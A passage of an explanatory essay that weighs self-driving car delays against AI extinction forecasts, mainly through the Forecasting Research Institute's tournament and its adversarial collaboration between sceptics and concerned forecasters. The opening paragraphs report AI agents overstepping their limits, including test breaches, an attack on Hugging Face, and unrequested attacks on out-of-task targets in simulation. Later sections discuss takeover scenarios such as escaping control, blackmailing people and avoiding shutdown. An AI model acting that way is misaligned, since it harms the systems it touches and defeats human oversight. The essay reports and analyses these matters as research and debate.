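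Sceptics can fairly say that these incidents did limited damage and that several arose from faulty test set-ups. Anthropic's three breaches happened because the tests were misconfigured, and in the Hugging Face case OpenAI had asked its agents to do cybersecurity work. An agent told to attack a practice target can reach a real one by mistake, without any hidden wish to escape. The companies also found the problems, disclosed them and stopped at least some of the work involved, which gives some support to the view that people notice early failures and correct them.

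The faulty set-ups are less reassuring as a guide to the future, because the people who made these mistakes work for the companies that know most about the agents, and thousands of less expert organisations will be setting up agents of their own. AISI also saw agents exceed their instructions without a faulty set-up. It tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in full simulation, with OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards switched off. The agent carried out an attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The earlier and less capable GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

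Cars have done harm during testing too. In March 2018, more than two years before Waymo opened its driverless service to the public, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. That car was on one street with an employee behind the wheel, and it was immediately clear whose it was. By contrast, when Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems on 16 July 2026, OpenAI had not yet discovered that its own agents were probably responsible. It did so on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended.

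## Does later arrival mean a lower chance of extinction?

People who cite self-driving cars to calm fears about AI often treat three separate claims as one: that capable AI will come later than its makers expect, that its effects will spread slowly, and that it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The cars are some evidence for the first two, but they are evidence for the third only if lateness or slowness makes catastrophe less likely. Someone might expect powerful AI in 2070 and still think it will probably kill everyone, or expect it in 2030 and think people will keep it under control.

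### The 2022 tournament and its sequel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the LEAP panel, has asked the same people about both AI's arrival and the risk of extinction. From June to October 2022 it held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters estimated the risks from the main threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For AI catastrophes more broadly, the figures were 12% and 2.13%.

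The two groups were much closer on the near future of AI. Superforecasters expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Language models had reached that standard by the end of 2025, earlier than either group expected. The five-year difference between these forecasts is unlikely to explain the eightfold difference in their estimates of extinction risk.

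To find out what does explain it, the institute brought 22 people together for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify evidence that would change their minds. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, who had all put extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. The organisers expected this group to put the risk above 10%, and began looking for members with names from Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two groups argued on a private forum and in fortnightly video calls between one member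 of each group.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy of less than $1 trillion a year. Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. At the end, the most worried sceptic said 2% and the least worried concerned participant said 2.4%, so the groups still did not overlap. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

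These medians show what else people disagree about when their estimates of catastrophe are this far apart. The organisers chose people because they disagreed, so the medians do not represent the views of experts or forecasters in general.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Such AI exists by 2100 but is not in wide use | 20.4% | 4% |
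| The world economy grows by more than 15% in some year by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The sceptics were not sceptical about arrival. They thought powerful AI was very likely this century, as the concerned group did.

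### How much of the gap delay can explain

The concerned forecasters' median for existential catastrophe, 20%, is about 167 times the sceptics' 0.12%. The history of self-driving cars might persuade a concerned forecaster to cut the chance of powerful AI before 2100 from 90% to 60%. If all the risk comes from such AI, an overall risk of 20% implies a 22% chance of catastrophe once it exists (20 ÷ 0.9). Multiplying that by 0.6 gives a new overall risk of 13%, which is still more than a hundred times the sceptics' median. To get down to 0.12% through delay alone, the forecaster would have to put the chance of powerful AI arriving this century at only about 0.5%.

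This calculation leaves out that later AI has less time to cause a catastrophe before 2100. AI that arrives in 2090 has only ten years. Suppose the 22% applies to AI that arrives in 2035, with the same risk in each of the 65 years that follow. AI that arrives in 2075 would then have 25 years at that yearly rate, for a total risk of about 9%. So a forty-year delay more than halves the risk by 2100, but part of the reduction is risk that has moved past 2100.

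Slow spread explains more of the gap than late arrival. The groups' dates for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future are 405 years apart, and three of the eleven sceptics answered "never". If the chance of this were the same every year and added up to 50% by 2450, it would be about 12% by 2100. If 22% of those cases ended in catastrophe, the risk would be about 2.6%, still some twenty times the sceptics' median. The sceptics may have thought the early decades safer than later ones, which would lower the figure further. However, this calculation assumes a delay of centuries, much longer than the decades that most people who cite self-driving cars have in mind.

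Newer forecasts also suggest that low estimates of extinction risk do not depend on expecting AI to arrive late. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports when the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel expected AGI, defined as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happened, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The superforecasters had been much more cautious than the experts about driverless taxis, but they were no more cautious about the date of AGI.

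These dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, so they make it look closer than the full forecasts do. If there is an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and half of that chance falls by 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%. The two groups may also have disagreed about how likely AGI is to come after 2100 or never, which the conditional dates don't show. And the panel is not the same set of people as the 2022 and 2023 participants. Still, a general belief that AGI is far away looks like a poor explanation for superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk.

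### Why slow change looked like safety

Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, which makes the rapid extinction of humanity unlikely. The concerned group started from what has happened when a more intelligent species arrived. For example, large mammals died out on most continents after humans reached them. The two groups were using different reference classes, and self-driving cars belong to the sceptics'. The cars' late arrival therefore gives the sceptics another example of slow change, but it gives the concerned group little reason to change its mind, because self-driving cars were never seen as a more intelligent species.

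The groups also built their estimates in opposite ways. A concerned participant with the alias Teshi explained that sceptics list the events that must all happen for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while concerned participants list the events that must all happen for humanity to survive.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that extinction takes five steps: powerful AI has to arrive, acquire dangerous goals, escape control, gain the means to kill everyone, and defeat every attempt to stop it. A forecaster who gives each step a 26% chance gets 0.26⁵, or 0.12%, while one who gives each step 72.5% gets 20%. Those totals are the two groups' medians, yet neither forecaster has an extreme view about any single step. If the second forecaster used the first one's 26% for arrival and kept 72.5% for the other steps, the estimate would fall from 20% to about 7%.

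Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is correct only if each one is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. An AI system clever enough to escape its developers is probably better than average at defeating attempts to stop it, so someone who judges each step in isolation will underestimate the overall probability. The same mistake can make the concerned group too pessimistic, since a society that solves one safety problem is more likely to solve the next.

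Much of the argument was about AI systems' goals. Sceptics pointed out that the range of possible goals is vast and that few of them require killing everyone. One sceptic, Gus, gave a 15% chance that a sentient AI would seek human extinction, and suspected that other sceptics would find that high. The concerned group replied that an AI system doesn't have to hate people to be dangerous, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off. This idea is known as instrumental convergence. The sceptics answered that it had been argued in theory but not shown in practice. The history of self-driving cars isn't evidence for either side, because the cars were late for reasons unrelated to goals.

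### Does a catastrophe need robots?

Some sceptics cited self-driving cars to explain why they expected AI to take so long to become dominant. They argued that even when AI can do 95% of mental work, a "long tail" of important tasks may still need people, as happened with driving. Sceptics also cited Moravec's paradox, and thought AI would need physical abilities to gain control of resources. One sceptic, Ash, doubted most extinction scenarios "w/o crazy advancement in robotics", and attributed this to knowing how hard it is to keep machines running.

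Ash's remark points to a serious problem for an AI system with the goal of outliving humanity. Data centres need electricity, spare parts and new chips, and people operate and repair the power stations and factories that supply them. A system that killed everyone before robots could do this work would soon shut down. A system with any long-term goal would therefore have a strong reason to keep people alive for as long as it needed their labour.

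The concerned group replied that an AI system could act through people. Quentin suggested that humans might carry out its plans willingly, or because they were bribed or blackmailed, and that it could do much of the rest by computer. A government might also misuse an AI system and then lose control of it. Vincent argued that a system worse than people at moving around could still be deadly if it was very good at breaking into computers and could manipulate people into handling dangerous pathogens. The agents that broke into companies' systems in 2026 did not need bodies, though breaking into a computer system is very different from causing a pandemic.

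These are good replies to the claim that AI can't do enormous harm without robots, but they don't solve the problem of maintenance, because after extinction there would be no technicians left to bribe. Pascal, another concerned participant, addressed that problem better by arguing that a system able to kill most people would probably be smart enough to develop better technology first and wait until it was certain of killing everyone. In that case, slow progress in robotics would postpone extinction without preventing it. Brooks, who is not optimistic about robots, predicted in 2018 that dexterous hands would be generally available by 2040. Robots that can run an economy need far more than good hands, but his date leaves sixty years to develop the rest before 2100.

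The maintenance problem also doesn't protect anyone from a system that doesn't plan ahead. Ike, a sceptic, noted that AI might create a chemical or biological tool for some other purpose and accidentally kill people with it, much as humans have unintentionally wiped out species. People might also use AI to cause extinction deliberately. The concerned group's median estimate for that by 2100 was 0.5% and the sceptics' was 0.03%, a much smaller gap than for extinction that AI causes intentionally (12% against 0.02%).

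Robotics also influenced the sceptics' arguments more than their numbers. The organisers asked whether, by 2030, an AI system with a suitable robot body could follow written instructions to assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari, or do something equally difficult. The median sceptic gave this a 5% chance and the median concerned participant 20%. Nine of the eleven sceptics said that success would not change their estimate of catastrophe. One of them, Flint, had written that AI would first need "major physical penetration in our lives", but thought success was 75% likely by 2030 and put the risk of catastrophe at 1.1% either way.

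If the sceptics had felt safe mainly because robots weren't capable enough, evidence that robots were improving quickly should have worried more than two of them. A model car may, however, be too small a test of what Flint had in mind.

### How hard it is to kill everyone

The sceptics thought it far easier for AI to kill most people than to kill everyone. Their median estimate was 1% for the death of over 60% of humanity and 0.12% for existential catastrophe, about an eighth as high. The concerned group's estimates for the same outcomes were 32% and 20%, which differ by a factor of only 1.6. The difficulty of killing the last survivors therefore accounts for roughly a fivefold difference between the groups. The remaining 32-fold difference is over whether AI will kill most people.

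Claire, one of the sceptics, mentioned Iqaluit, the capital of the Canadian territory of Nunavut. The city has nearly 10,000 people and can be reached only by air or sea. Ike, another sceptic, mentioned the more than seven million people in rural Papua New Guinea who live mostly by subsistence farming. The concerned group answered that an AI system that had run the world for years could have changed where people live, learned where to find them and developed new weapons.

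Pascal tried to work out how rich the world would have to be before an AI system could kill everyone using less than a thousandth of its resources. If AI made the economy grow by 15% a year for 30 years, the economy would be 66 times as large, and Pascal thought so small a share was unlikely to be enough without some radical new technology. With 30% growth a year, the economy would be about 2,600 times as large, and Pascal thought that share was fairly likely to be enough. Flint agreed that the share of resources required would matter. If they are right, slow economic change offers some protection, because killing everyone would continue to take a larger share of the available resources.

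Kim, a sceptic, also argued that a weak AI system is most threatened by people but would probably fail to kill them, while a very powerful one could succeed but has little reason to try. The concerned group objected that a powerful system might still seek the Earth's resources, or might make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect of using them.

Slow growth is not a dependable sign of safety either. Ten of the 22 participants said a year of 15% world growth by 2070 would raise their estimates of the risk of catastrophe, eight said it would lower them and four said it would make no difference. Stella, in the concerned group, reasoned that such growth under human control would show that people had learned to manage powerful AI. Vincent, in the same group, thought it would show that AI was powerful enough to be dangerous. He also expected companies to take a long time to roll AI out, so growth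 might stay gradual "even as we approach very dangerous capabilities". On that view, the economy could look as normal as the sceptics expect until a catastrophe happened.

### What extra time is worth

Delay could permanently reduce the danger if people used the time to make AI safer. The concerned participants' median estimate of the risk was 2% if, by 2030, researchers had a theoretical solution to the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, and most people who had thought carefully about the solution agreed that it should work. Without a solution, their median estimate was about 24%.

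If those two figures also hold for later dates and researchers have a 3% chance of finding a solution each year, a twenty-year delay would give them a 46% chance of finding one and reduce the risk from 24% to about 14%. With a 10% chance each year, the risk would fall to about 5%. If nobody works on the problem, the delay would not reduce the risk at all. The benefit of a delay therefore depends on what people do in the meantime, which we can't infer from the lateness of self-driving cars.

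Safety researchers gain time when dangerous abilities take longer to develop, but they gain much less when hospitals and small firms are slow to buy AI products, because laboratories can keep building more capable systems.

Early accidents could help by alarming people before the danger becomes extreme. James, a sceptic, compared humanity to an immune system that responds when something bad happens. On one call, a moderator from the institute cited self-driving cars as a technology that regulators had slowed, and expected governments to restrict AI if it caused early accidents. The concerned group countered that regulation usually comes years after the first problems, and that companies and governments have strong incentives to keep developing AI.

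Six concerned participants lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them cited the response of governments and the public after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. One of the three went from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason.

The participants did not agree on what a serious warning would mean for the level of risk. The organisers described two hypothetical AI incidents before 2030, each killing many people and the second more than the first. When the concerned group spent about ten minutes on the question, its median risk of existential catastrophe after such incidents was 37%. When it spent about an hour on a slightly different version, the median was 17%, lower than if the incidents had not happened. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Deadly accidents could be a sign that AI is out of control, or they could shock governments into acting, and these forecasters had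 no stable view of which was more likely.

Less deadly warnings might be easier to interpret. The most useful question for bringing the two sides closer together was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI systems could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a controlled setting. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe tenfold, to 1%, if it happened. The concerned group gave it a 25% chance and would become slightly less worried if it didn't happen. But for a typical pair from opposite sides, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between their risk estimates from 22.7 percentage points to only 21.5.

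James also described a "warning paradox". His low estimate depended partly on the high estimates of safety researchers, because he expected their worry to prompt work that would make AI safer. If people hear that self-driving cars were late and decide there is no hurry, less of that work will get done, and James's estimate will be too low.

### The same danger at a later date

The groups' estimates were much closer together when the organisers asked about a broader set of harms over the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in well-being to below 4 on a scale of 0 to 10. The median country scored about 5.7 on that scale in 2020–2022. The table gives each group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause at least one of these harms.

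| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Whole period | 30% | 40% |

The figures for the separate periods don't add up to the totals because each is a median of different people's answers. They also don't show that the groups nearly agree about extinction. For the years before 2100, the sceptics gave a 4% chance that human misuse of AI would cause a large fall in well-being, over thirty times their estimate for existential catastrophe.

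These sceptics' low figure for 2100 partly reflects the question's cutoff date. They expected much of the harm to come later than the concerned group expected, and James said his view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. The sceptics' 20% for 2200 to 3023 averages under 3% a century over more than eight centuries, so by their own figures the most dangerous century is the next one.

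Nobody has shown that they can forecast this far ahead. Most of the evidence on forecasting skill comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. Many participants stressed how uncertain they were, and several sceptics thought their own figures were alarmingly high. Gus called a 1% risk high. Blake, who put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.2%, said a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance.
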